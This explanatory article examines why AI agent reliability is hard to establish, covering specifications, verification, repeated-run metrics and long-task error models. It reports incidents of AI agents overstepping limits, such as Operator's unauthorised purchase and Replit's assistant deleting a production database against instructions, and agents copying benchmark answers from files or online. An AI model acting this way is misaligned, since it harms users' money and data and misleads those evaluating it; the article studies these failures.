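# Robustness and the deployment of general AI agents: why reliability is hard to prove

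## What it means to prove an AI agent reliable

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent booking a trip searches for flights, compares prices, fills in forms and pays, choosing each action based on the result of the last. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network trained mainly on text, with ordinary software that passes the model's choices to the tools.

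Companies now give agents work in which a mistake can cost money or destroy data, so someone has to judge beforehand whether an agent is dependable enough. That requires distinguishing reliability from capability, which people often confuse. Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and developers usually report it as an average success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Reliability is how dependably the system does what its users require in the conditions it will actually meet, including how often and how badly it fails.

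An AI agent can be capable without being reliable. In 2025 OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for its user, made a purchase the user had not authorised, skipping the confirmation it should have asked for. It was capable enough to find its way through a shop and pay, but it served its user badly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, list this beside a worse incident, in which the software company Replit's coding assistant deleted a live production database although its instructions forbade this. They also point out that a system can be reliable without being very capable, as with a pocket calculator, which can do very little but does it almost perfectly.

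Robustness is the part of reliability that concerns whether an agent keeps working when inputs or conditions change. The change may come by chance, as when a website renames a button, or from an adversary trying to make the agent fail. Rabanser and colleagues leave attackers out of their measurements, but anyone who puts an agent on the open web has to consider both. A claim of reliability requires a specification, which is a statement of required and forbidden behaviour precise enough to check a system against. It must also name the operating conditions, meaning the range of tasks, users, tools and environments it covers. Alignment is a separate property that concerns whether a system is trying to do what its developers and users intend. An agent could be trying to do what they intend and still pay the wrong invoice because two suppliers have similar names.

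### One success against every case

Watching an agent book one flight shows that it can book flights, but reveals very little about whether it books them reliably. Reliability covers every booking people will ask it to make, including trips with four legs, fares that sell out halfway through, sites that stop responding, and pages where a stranger has planted text to mislead the agent.

A little notation makes the gap plain. Write X for the set of situations in the operating conditions, a(x) for what the agent does in situation x, and S(x, a(x)) for the statement that this behaviour meets the specification. Then:

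- Capability: for some x in X, S(x, a(x)) holds.
- Reliability, in its strict form: for every x in X, S(x, a(x)) holds.

One success proves that an agent can do a task, but no number of successes proves the strict reliability claim, that it will succeed in every situation the claim covers, while some of those situations remain untested. One failure is enough to refute it. A browser agent can't be tested in every situation, because the situations include every web page it might open. Language models also usually choose their output partly at random, so an agent may do different things on two runs of the same task. The reliability claim therefore has to cover every run as well as every situation, and passing a task once doesn't prove that the agent will pass it again.

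Hardly anyone holds a complex machine to the strict form. Engineers instead require only that, in normal use, the probability of a specified kind of failure be at most a small number ε per task, hour or mile. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Specifying the kind of failure matters because an average success rate counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted file equally.

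The weaker claim, that an agent fails only at some low rate, can survive a counterexample. But the rate holds only for the mix of situations it is based on, so an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks with patient office staff may do far worse with the general public. The rate also doesn't apply to attackers, who choose their inputs deliberately. If one input in a billion makes the agent send money to a stranger, an attacker will search for that input and, once he finds it, can use it as often as he likes.

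### Software that nobody wrote

Programmers have always had to deal with claims about all inputs, and with written software they can check some of these claims by reading the code. For example, a reviewer can see that the line "if the amount exceeds the balance, refuse the payment" covers every amount anyone will ever enter. A neural network contains no such line, so reviewers can't check its behavior this way.

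Pushmeet Kohli, then a principal scientist at the AI company DeepMind, explained how machine learning differs from traditional programming in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). Programmers used to write down how a system should behave. In machine learning, they state what it should do, typically through examples of inputs and the desired outputs, and a training algorithm finds a way to do it. The examples are only a partial specification, because countless programs fit any finite set of examples but behave differently on other inputs. Training settles on one of these programs, which no person wrote. People can't read it line by line, because it consists of numbers. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) mentioned hundreds of millions of these numbers in *Identifying and eliminating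 bugs in learned predictive models*, and the models inside today's agents are much larger.

It is easy to check a trained network on its own training examples by running them all and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. Its behaviour on other inputs is uncertain and can be very strange. Kohli and colleagues show a picture of a sloth that a network labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. When they alter each pixel by less than 1% of its range, which no human viewer would notice, the same network labels the picture a race car, again with more than 99% confidence.

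Kohli used the example of a job interview to explain why people read too much into a system's good answers. An interviewer can ask a candidate a few questions and form a fair idea of how the candidate will handle others, because the interviewer is also human and knows roughly how people think. This would work less well with a bird. The interviewer has no basis for assuming that a neural network thinks like a person, so a run of good answers from one is much weaker evidence of how it will handle other questions.

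Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and a score rewards some outcomes over others. The score also specifies only part of what the developers want. Plain-language instructions do not solve the problem either. Replit's assistant received the order not to touch the database as text, and whether a model obeys such text in every situation also depends on what its training happened to produce.

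### The seatbelt and the benchmark

The interview with Kohli is an early and clear statement of the view that reliability belongs at the centre of AI development. Wiblin compared AI development to bridge building, where nobody hires a separate team to stop bridges falling down, because staying up is part of what makes a bridge good. Kohli agreed, and objected to the idea that safety work takes away from the real work. He gave the example of a driver without a seatbelt, who will very probably arrive safely after one kilometre, but is considerably less likely than a driver wearing one to complete a drive around the planet.

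As a hypothetical example, suppose the chance of a serious accident is one in 100,000 per kilometre driven. The risk is negligible on a trip to the shops, but over 40,000 kilometres, about the length of the equator, the chance of at least one accident is about 33%. Risk accumulates in the same way when an agent works through hundreds of steps without supervision. The argument is weaker when the job is short and a person checks the result, and Kohli allowed for that. He thought an experiment or a proof of concept could go without such assurance, since how much care a system needs depends on its use.

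He also warned Wiblin about benchmarks: "Solving that data set does not imply that you have solved that problem." His example was transcription. Machines were already fast and quite accurate at it, but nobody would rely on one at the United Nations if a wrong word could start a war. A machine would have the same average score there as in ordinary use, but a single error could do far more harm, which the score doesn't measure.

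Kohli drew a related lesson from computer security. It is no defence of a program that it has a flaw but nobody will find it. Either nature will find it, because enough people use the program, or an adversary will. (He went further and held that the problems of robustness and of alignment are at bottom quite similar.)

### DeepMind's three routes

In the same year, Kohli's group proposed three ways to remove bugs from learned systems. They used the programmer's definition of a bug, which is any behaviour inconsistent with the specification.

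One way to assess an agent's reliability is to test it against its specification by searching for the worst case. Kohli and colleagues built an adversary, a program that searches for the situations most likely to make the system fail. The usual practice in machine learning, training on one set of data and testing on another, measures average performance instead. They report that the adversary found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find or missed altogether. In one experiment, agents that matched humans on average at navigating 3D mazes failed completely on certain mazes, some of them surprisingly simple. Random sampling almost never produced such a maze. The method's weakness is that a search may find no failures only because it was a poor search. Many image classifiers looked robust against weak attacks and then scored close to 0% against stronger ones.

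Another route is to train the network to meet the specification. Suppose the requirement is that small changes to an image must not change its label. Each pixel may vary within a narrow range, and together these ranges form a box that contains every permitted version of the image. The trainers calculate the range of outputs the box can produce from the network's first layer, then from each later layer in turn. This gives a bound on how badly the network could perform on any image in the box. The bound is quick to compute, so they can train the network to reduce it. DeepMind used this technique, called interval bound propagation, to lower the proven upper limit on the error rate an adversary could cause on two standard sets of small images.

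Formal verification, the last route, aims to prove mathematically that a finished network meets its specification for every input in a stated set. Kohli said that trying the inputs one at a time would use up all the computation in the universe, even for a very small network. The verifier instead works with a few equations that enclose an infinite set of inputs, just as six flat surfaces enclose the infinitely many points in a room. DeepMind's method was sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, but incomplete, because its bounds are too loose to prove some true properties.

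Only the bounding methods can prove the "for every x" part of the strict claim. Kohli and colleagues wrote that no amount of testing can formally guarantee that a system will behave as its makers want. Two years earlier, the cleverhans blog's *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) had said, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test." By 2019 there were real proofs, but mostly about image classifiers and narrow properties, such as a label staying the same under tiny changes to the input. A rule like "Never spend the user's money without asking" is much harder to put into equations, and Kohli thought that specifying what a system should do would prove harder than verifying that it does it.

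He was still optimistic because of the history of ordinary software. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Yet engineers have good tools for termination analysis, which can prove that a great many real programs do stop. Windows often crashed to the "Blue Screen of Death" until decades of work on testing and verification made such failures rare. A proof that no tool can handle every case therefore doesn't rule out tools that handle most of the cases people care about.

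It's less clear how far the precedent applies to neural networks. If a termination checker can't handle a loop, the programmer can rewrite the loop until it can, but nobody can rewrite an individual piece of a neural network this way. Kohli saw an advantage in networks, which consist of a few simple kinds of operation, so their bounds are easier to calculate than those of a messy conventional program. But he and his co-authors also wrote that same spring that networks' scale and lack of structure make the software engineers' tools extremely hard to adapt. Both observations seem right, since the operations are simple but there are far too many of them.

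### How capable agents are in late 2026

Agents have become very capable. The best-known measure is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a figure of 4 minutes for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was completing some tasks that take a skilled person roughly 16 hours, though METR cautioned that measurements at that length are noisy.

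Figures from real work are lower but rising quickly. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents independently complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, from the Russian outlet iXBT, 2026). Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Some of the failures must be on tasks the agents can't do at all, so they still need to become more capable. But succeeding half the time is also a low standard. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's internal work using an 80% success threshold and found that the length of task its agents can manage grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

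OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, illustrates both quantities. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, the model answered 62.5% of the questions on a benchmark about real spreadsheets and reports correctly in all five attempts, and got the other 37.5% wrong at least once. One of the benchmark's questions was to work out what California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport from its expenditure reports.

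## Stating what the agent must and must not do

Anyone showing that an agent is fit for a particular job must first write down the operating conditions, the important failures ranked by severity, and how often the organisation will tolerate each failure. Every later test depends on these choices, and none of them has an obviously right answer.

### An agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent opens each emailed invoice, compares it with the company's order and delivery records, and sends the money. It handles 1,000 invoices a day, taking about 20 steps for each. The company requires at most one wrongful payment per 100,000 invoices, which is one every 100 days, or one in two million steps.

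The company first sets the operating conditions, which define the invoices the agent must handle. A claim covering every invoice that arrives would be the most useful but the hardest to support, because it would include foreign currencies, handwritten bills and unknown suppliers. The company therefore limits the range to invoices in English and in pounds, for up to £10,000, from suppliers on its register. Something then has to recognise invoices outside this range, and if the agent does this, its mistakes in sorting them count as failures too. The operating conditions include fraud whatever limits the company sets, because anyone can email it an invoice.

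The company then lists what counts as a failure. If the list included only wrongful payments, an agent that never paid anyone would have a perfect record, so the list must also include failures to act. The company also limits how often the agent may bother a clerk for no reason.

| Failure | Severity | Highest tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful payment | Severe | 1 per 100,000 invoices |
| Valid invoice still unpaid on its due date | Moderate | 1 per 1,000 invoices |
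| Referral to a clerk who has nothing to decide | Minor | 1 per 20 invoices |

At 1,000 invoices a day, this allows one late payment and 50 needless referrals daily. The company counts wrongful payments rather than pounds lost, so a £40 duplicate counts the same as £10,000 sent to a thief. It prefers this count because an auditor can check it easily, and it relies on the £10,000 limit to cap the damage from any single mistake.

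The company's limit of one wrongful payment in 100,000 is stricter than the average loss would justify. If a wrongful payment costs £2,000 on average and a £2 check by a clerk catches every one, checking each invoice is worthwhile only when more than one payment in 1,000 would otherwise be wrongful. The company sets a limit 100 times lower because software errors often come in batches. The same flaw can send out hundreds of wrong payments before anyone notices, and a thief can repeat a trick that works.

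Written out, the specification has four clauses:

1. The agent handles invoices in English and in pounds, for up to £10,000, from suppliers on the register. It sends every other invoice to a clerk.
2. It pays each valid invoice once, in full, by the due date.
3. It makes no wrongful payment. A payment is wrongful if it goes to an account other than the supplier's account on the register, differs from the amount owed, repeats an earlier payment, or is for goods that the company did not order or has not received.
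4. If it lacks the information to judge an invoice, it sends the invoice to a clerk.

This does not settle some ordinary cases. Suppose a thief phones the accounts department, poses as a supplier and persuades a clerk to change the supplier's bank account on the register. The agent then pays a genuine invoice into the thief's account. The company loses the money, but the payment passes every test in clause 3.

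Or suppose the company orders 100 chairs, 98 arrive, and the supplier bills for 100 and promises the other two next week. Paying in full means paying for goods the company has not received, while paying for 98 may mean paying less than the amount owed. Clause 4 doesn't help, because the agent knows exactly what arrived.

In a third case, the agent pays an invoice twice, notices within a minute and cancels the second payment before the money leaves the bank. It is unclear from the wording whether a cancelled payment counts as a payment.

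Gaps like these can decide whether an agent meets its requirement. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 involves a short delivery and the agent always pays those in full, making 100 such payments in every 100,000 invoices. The agent may be within its limit if the company considers these payments acceptable, but it is failing at 100 times the permitted rate if the company does not. A requirement this strict needs wording that settles all but the rarest cases.

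OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains how OpenAI writes rules of behaviour for its models, gives a good check on the wording. Given a realistic request, one reader should be able to write a response that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rules. The company could test its own wording this way by giving two of its accountants the same few hundred old invoices and seeing where they disagree.

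### You can only verify what you can specify

In Wiblin and Harris's podcast interview with Kohli, Wiblin asked whether formal verification would ever work for the machine learning systems people want to use. Kohli thought a more pertinent question was whether people could specify what they wanted, because "you can only verify what you can specify." Researchers have nothing to prove without a statement of what the system should do, however good their tools are.

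For Kohli, a lot depends on whether someone can write the property as an equation. Part of clause 3 passes this test. Write R(s) for the account on the register for supplier s. Then:

- For every payment p, account(p) = R(supplier(p)).

A few lines of code can check this for each payment, and a guard can enforce it. A guard is ordinary software around the model that permits or blocks its actions by fixed rules. The requirement that the agent pay only genuine invoices is harder to check. An invoice is genuine if the supplier sent it, in good faith, for something the company bought. A clerk judges this from the layout, the tone of the email and years of dealing with the supplier, and nobody has an equation for that judgment.

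Kohli gave the example of explaining what a car is. Someone describes it as a thing with four wheels, but then a child goes past on a four-wheeled scooter, so the speaker adds that a car is bigger and that people sit inside it. Each correction relies on other concepts that the listener must already share, and Kohli doubted that we could assume a machine shares them.

An equation can also be precise but wrong. Suppose a student wants a program that sorts a list of numbers but specifies only that each number in the output must be smaller than the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The equation for payments is incomplete in a similar way, since it still holds after the thief has changed the register.

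The more general an agent is, the harder it is to state what it must and must not do. Kohli pointed out that in a narrow domain, the specification language can be narrow too. Most of the company's requirements, for example, concern accounts, amounts, dates and orders. A system that could in principle solve any problem would need a language for stating requirements about anything, and he considered finding one a challenge specific to general AI. The two options he saw were to build a translator between the machine's concepts and human ones, or to build a machine whose concepts already resemble ours.

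Language models have since made part of this look easy, because people can now instruct an agent in plain English. Kohli also worried about whether the machine understands the concept behind a word or merely imitates people who do. He agreed with Wiblin that one way to find out is to change the situation and see whether the system still applies the concept correctly. To test whether an agent understands what a duplicate invoice is, for example, a tester could change the invoice number but keep the goods and the date, then keep the number and change the goods. This gives useful evidence, but only about one concept at a time.

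### Policies for models as specifications

Developers of general models have tried to specify behaviour in prose, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority, so that OpenAI's fixed rules override a developer's instructions, which override a user's (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI had added rules for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and an update in August 2026 dealt mainly with other matters, such as conversations with teenagers.

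Some of the rules for agents are almost as easy to check as an equation. An agent must stay within a scope it has agreed with the user, and OpenAI suggests recording this scope in a form with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours before it books anything. A program can add up the bookings and compare the total with $4,000. (Someone still has to decide whether a refundable deposit counts.)

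Other rules call for judgement. OpenAI says the assistant should minimise side effects, keep its actions proportionate to the goal and avoid unexpected, lasting harm that the user might not have meant to allow. Sensible people could disagree about whether a given action was proportionate.

Anthropic relies on judgement more openly. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), it accepts that clear rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to identify, and that relying on judgement sacrifices some of this. It generally prefers judgement anyway, because rules fail in situations their authors did not foresee. It also worries that a model may draw a broad lesson from a narrow rule. A model that learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it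 is talking to.

Anthropic thinks rules make the most sense where errors would have severe consequences, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. At least the last condition applies to the invoice agent, which pays strangers who email it, so even by Anthropic's reasoning the agent needs some firm rules.

Developers also have to judge whether a model has followed such a document, and OpenAI largely uses another model to do this. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) selected 225 points from the Model Spec and tested them with 596 short conversations. GPT-5 Thinking used the Model Spec and a short marking guide to score each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. In one conversation, the developer has told the model that every answer must be a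 single haiku, and the user asks for three. Under the marking guide, only a single haiku is acceptable.

Guo and Wolfe write that the Model Spec should in theory be enough for the grader, but that in practice the guides made grading more accurate. The Model Spec, though long, therefore needed 596 guides to supplement it, and researchers reviewed each by hand. Compliance ranged from 72% for the older GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader. Guo and Wolfe tested the guides against human verdicts on sample responses, which offers some protection against a grader that favours its own style.

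These scores are of limited use to someone certifying an agent. The published tests use everyday requests rather than attacks, and they leave out agents, whose behaviour OpenAI measures internally. With two or three conversations per point, the tests can indicate where a model tends to go wrong, but they can't support a claim of anything close to one failure in 100,000. OpenAI also describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do. It says the Spec covers the model rather than the whole product, but the invoice company has to answer for the whole product.

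In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, points to a similar gap in OpenAI's safety report on its coding agent GPT-5.3-Codex. The report discusses actions that destroy data but contains no clear test of whether the agent pauses for approval when it should. Chan notes that a ban on certain content is easier to assess than a rule for balancing two principles. He also warns that pressure to show compliance could lead developers to make their rules vaguer or leave out the difficult ones.

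### When the specification is wrong

Every test contains a specification, and a mistake in it makes the result unreliable. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard benchmark for coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. The agent changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change solves the problem. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. These roughly 82 problems make up about one in six of the whole benchmark. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

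The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This makes the flawed tests worse, because an agent that remembers the expected solution passes where an agent that works out a different correct solution may fail.

Because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, it was likely to find tests that were too strict. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the problems that models pass, which people have less reason to check. For the invoice agent, leniency is more dangerous. If the answer key wrongly marks full payment for 98 chairs as correct, the agent will pass by doing something the company forbids. OpenAI later audited another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in July 2026. A company that builds its own test should expect to audit it too, and should inspect a sample of the passes by hand as well as the failures.

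### Leaving the model to infer what people meant

Current models cope well with loose instructions, but "pay our suppliers sensibly" may still leave too much to the agent. OpenAI thinks intelligence can often substitute for detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics. Being helpful and safe, however, involves trade-offs on which people disagree, and intelligence alone can't determine which trade-off to make. OpenAI adds that ambiguity does more harm as models act more independently.

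The reply is right about how agents behave. If 98 chairs arrive with a bill for 100, a good model will probably notice the mismatch and ask about it, whereas an older program would have paid. OpenAI wants its models to act this way. In one of its examples, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant offers to archive them instead so that the user can get them back. Such an agent should fail less often in cases that its written rules don't cover.

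But whoever certifies the agent has to count its failures, which requires a definition of failure that doesn't come from the agent. An agent judged by its own reading of "sensibly" will almost always pass. There also isn't always a single intention to infer. The finance director may want to hold back the money for the two missing chairs, while the purchasing manager would rather keep the supplier happy. The agent can only guess whose wish to follow, and may guess differently tomorrow. It may also understand a wish without acting on it, a distinction that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has drawn. Replit's assistant broke an order that needed no interpretation.

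Capable models are more useful to the certifier as drafting assistants, because they can invent hundreds of awkward cases for people to rule on before the agent starts work. Guo and Wolfe similarly used models to help write their test conversations, then reviewed each one. OpenAI compares this kind of process to case law, which settles questions that the writers of a constitution could not foresee.

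The invoice company can settle its own three cases in the same way. It does not count paying into an account a thief has altered as the agent's failure, and it sets a separate requirement for the staff who maintain the register. It counts a repeated payment as wrongful only if the money leaves the bank. The agent refers short deliveries to a clerk, and because they affect one invoice in 1,000, this adds about one referral a day.

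## Measuring consistency over repeated runs and long tasks

Once the invoice company has decided what counts as a failure, it may find in testing that its agent pays an invoice correctly in one run and pays the same invoice twice in the next. Running each task only once can't show this inconsistency, so researchers repeat each task and report one of two numbers.

### Passing once and passing every time

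The number pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of k runs of a task, while pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. If the agent succeeds with probability p each time and the runs are independent, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 80% of independent runs, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (pass@5) and a 33% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). Pass@5 is the relevant measure for a programmer who can ask for five versions of a function and keep whichever passes her tests. For an agent that issues refunds, pass^5 matters more, because each customer gets only one run.

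Pass^k can also distinguish between agents with the same average success rate over a set of tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time on 100 tasks. The first solves the same 80 tasks in every run and never solves the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance of solving any task in each run. The first agent's pass^5 is 80% and the second's is 33%. The first is easier to deploy because its owner can identify the 20 tasks it always fails and give them to a person.

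Testers don't know p, so they run a task several times and calculate the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 6 successes in 8 runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs are double successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 54%. (Squaring 6/8 gives 56%, which is slightly too generous.)

The measure pass^k comes from τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates customer service. The agent talks with a customer over several turns, consults a database and takes actions such as issuing refunds, changing bookings and processing cancellations.

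An agent should give two customers with the same claim the same answer. Princeton's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a letter to a US government standards body, describes an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and refuses it in the other two. The letter treats this inconsistency as a security weakness as well as a legal risk, because the company is enforcing its own policy at random. It also cites a real 2024 case in which New York City's chatbot gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question.

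### Twelve measures of reliability

The letter draws on the study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. They took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and devised twelve measures for them.

| Dimension | Question | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, cost |
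| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Faulty tools, altered data formats and interfaces, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, and a score combining the two |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

The first version, in February 2026, covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The published version covers 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. GAIA is a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps.

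For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is now the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures agreement between runs. In a November 2026 copy of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, close to the 0.83 scored by the agent with the best overall reliability. Readers therefore need the success rate to interpret a consistency score.

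No agent in the tracker scores above 0.87. An agent could score 0.83 by succeeding in four runs out of five on about a quarter of its tasks and getting the same result every time on the rest. That is a lot of variation, given that Rabanser and colleagues turned off random word choice wherever a model allowed it, which left only causes such as rounding differences and server load.

The agents tended to pick the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of approaching a task, so its runs differ more.

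To test reworded instructions, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each one. "Cancel my subscription" might become "end my plan". The tests also made tools fail on purpose with a probability of 20%. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but paraphrases hurt some of them badly, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a human clerk. The tracker's scores for paraphrased instructions range from 0.96 down to 0.76, which means the worst agent lost about a quarter of its successes when only the wording changed.

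After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it claims 80% confidence. Newer models are noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, and on GAIA it has not improved. An agent that claims 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which work a person should check. The tracker's discrimination scores range from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. An invoice agent with such scores could not be trusted to choose which invoices to refer to a clerk.

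Severity needs its own measure because the compliance measure would count each incident as one violation, whether it was Operator buying a dozen eggs without authorisation for $31 of a Washington Post journalist's money or Replit's assistant deleting a database. The severity measure scores a violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so a lost database counts at most four times as much as a minor slip, a ratio few companies would accept. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, although recent models broke the rules much less often overall.

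### How far to trust the Princeton results

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability. According to the tracker, the newest models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

Part of the contrast comes from how the overall score is calculated. It is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and it omits safety because an average would hide rare disasters. Accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the agents, but the agent with 17% accuracy still scores 0.69 out of 1, and the best agent scores 0.87. A score that varies so little is bound to look flat next to accuracy. The individual measures, such as discrimination, are better evidence than the comparison of slopes.

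Rabanser and colleagues call their choice of measures and weights subjective, and list other limits. They left out attacks, ran each benchmark with only one set of surrounding software, and relied on a language model to judge violations. They also used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. Each remaining task is therefore worth almost 4% of the score.

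Five runs are also too few to approve an agent for work where a 10% failure rate would be a disaster, though they are enough to expose an erratic one. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time will pass all five runs 59% of the time, and so look perfectly consistent.

The tracker also records mistakes that the team has since corrected. The original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task whose five runs did not all agree, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Four outside readers independently spotted the error. On GAIA, agents could read the correct answers in a file they had been given for another purpose, or find copies of the benchmark online. An agent that copies an answer succeeds every time, which makes it look consistent as well as capable. The team closed these loopholes and says the general trend still holds.

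### Small errors over many steps

Repeating a short task shows how an agent's results vary, but most of the tasks people want to delegate are long. If an agent gets each step right with probability q, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability q^n. At 99.9% per step, it completes 20 steps 98% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. To complete 100 steps 99% of the time, it needs a success rate of 99.99% per step.

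Real agents can do better than this because they sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but repairs nine in ten of them has an effective accuracy of 99.9% per step, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none. It completes the 100 steps about 90% of the time.

Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models both the plan and the knowledge they needed, so that only the execution could go wrong. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, and models erred more often when their earlier errors were in view. The results also give reason for optimism about progress, because tiny gains in accuracy per step greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. If every step has the same independent chance of success, raising accuracy from 99%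 to 99.5% doubles the number of steps an agent can complete without error half the time, from 69 to 138.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested the formula on 10,664 runs by nine models, using generated tasks of varying length. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task type, the q^n pattern fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop. In the other eight, performance dropped suddenly, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. A sudden drop is worse for testers, because they see no sign of it if their tests stop just short of that length.

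### Toby Ord's half-life model

The steps in METR's tasks have no fixed size, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length in human working time instead. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of the work a human would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. If T is that half-life, the probability of completing a task of length t is:

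- S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth of it. Each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

To estimate time horizons, METR runs a model about eight times on each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports where this curve crosses 50% and 80%. Ord's curve fitted the early data about as well, with one parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which Ord's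 curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes.

Ord's model is much less accurate for a later agent, Claude Opus 4.5. On its original task suite, METR gave this agent a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times too long. These estimates are noisy, and METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on their limits that the true 50% horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. But even from the bottom of METR's interval, 1 hour 49 minutes, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, still longer than the 27 minutes METR estimated. The model overestimates this agent's reliability on short tasks, which are the ones a cautious company would give it.

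In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate, persuaded by Gus Hamilton's analysis. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k to the half-life formula. The risk of failure per minute is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were all below 1 for AI agents, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord took this to mean that agents are most likely to fail early.

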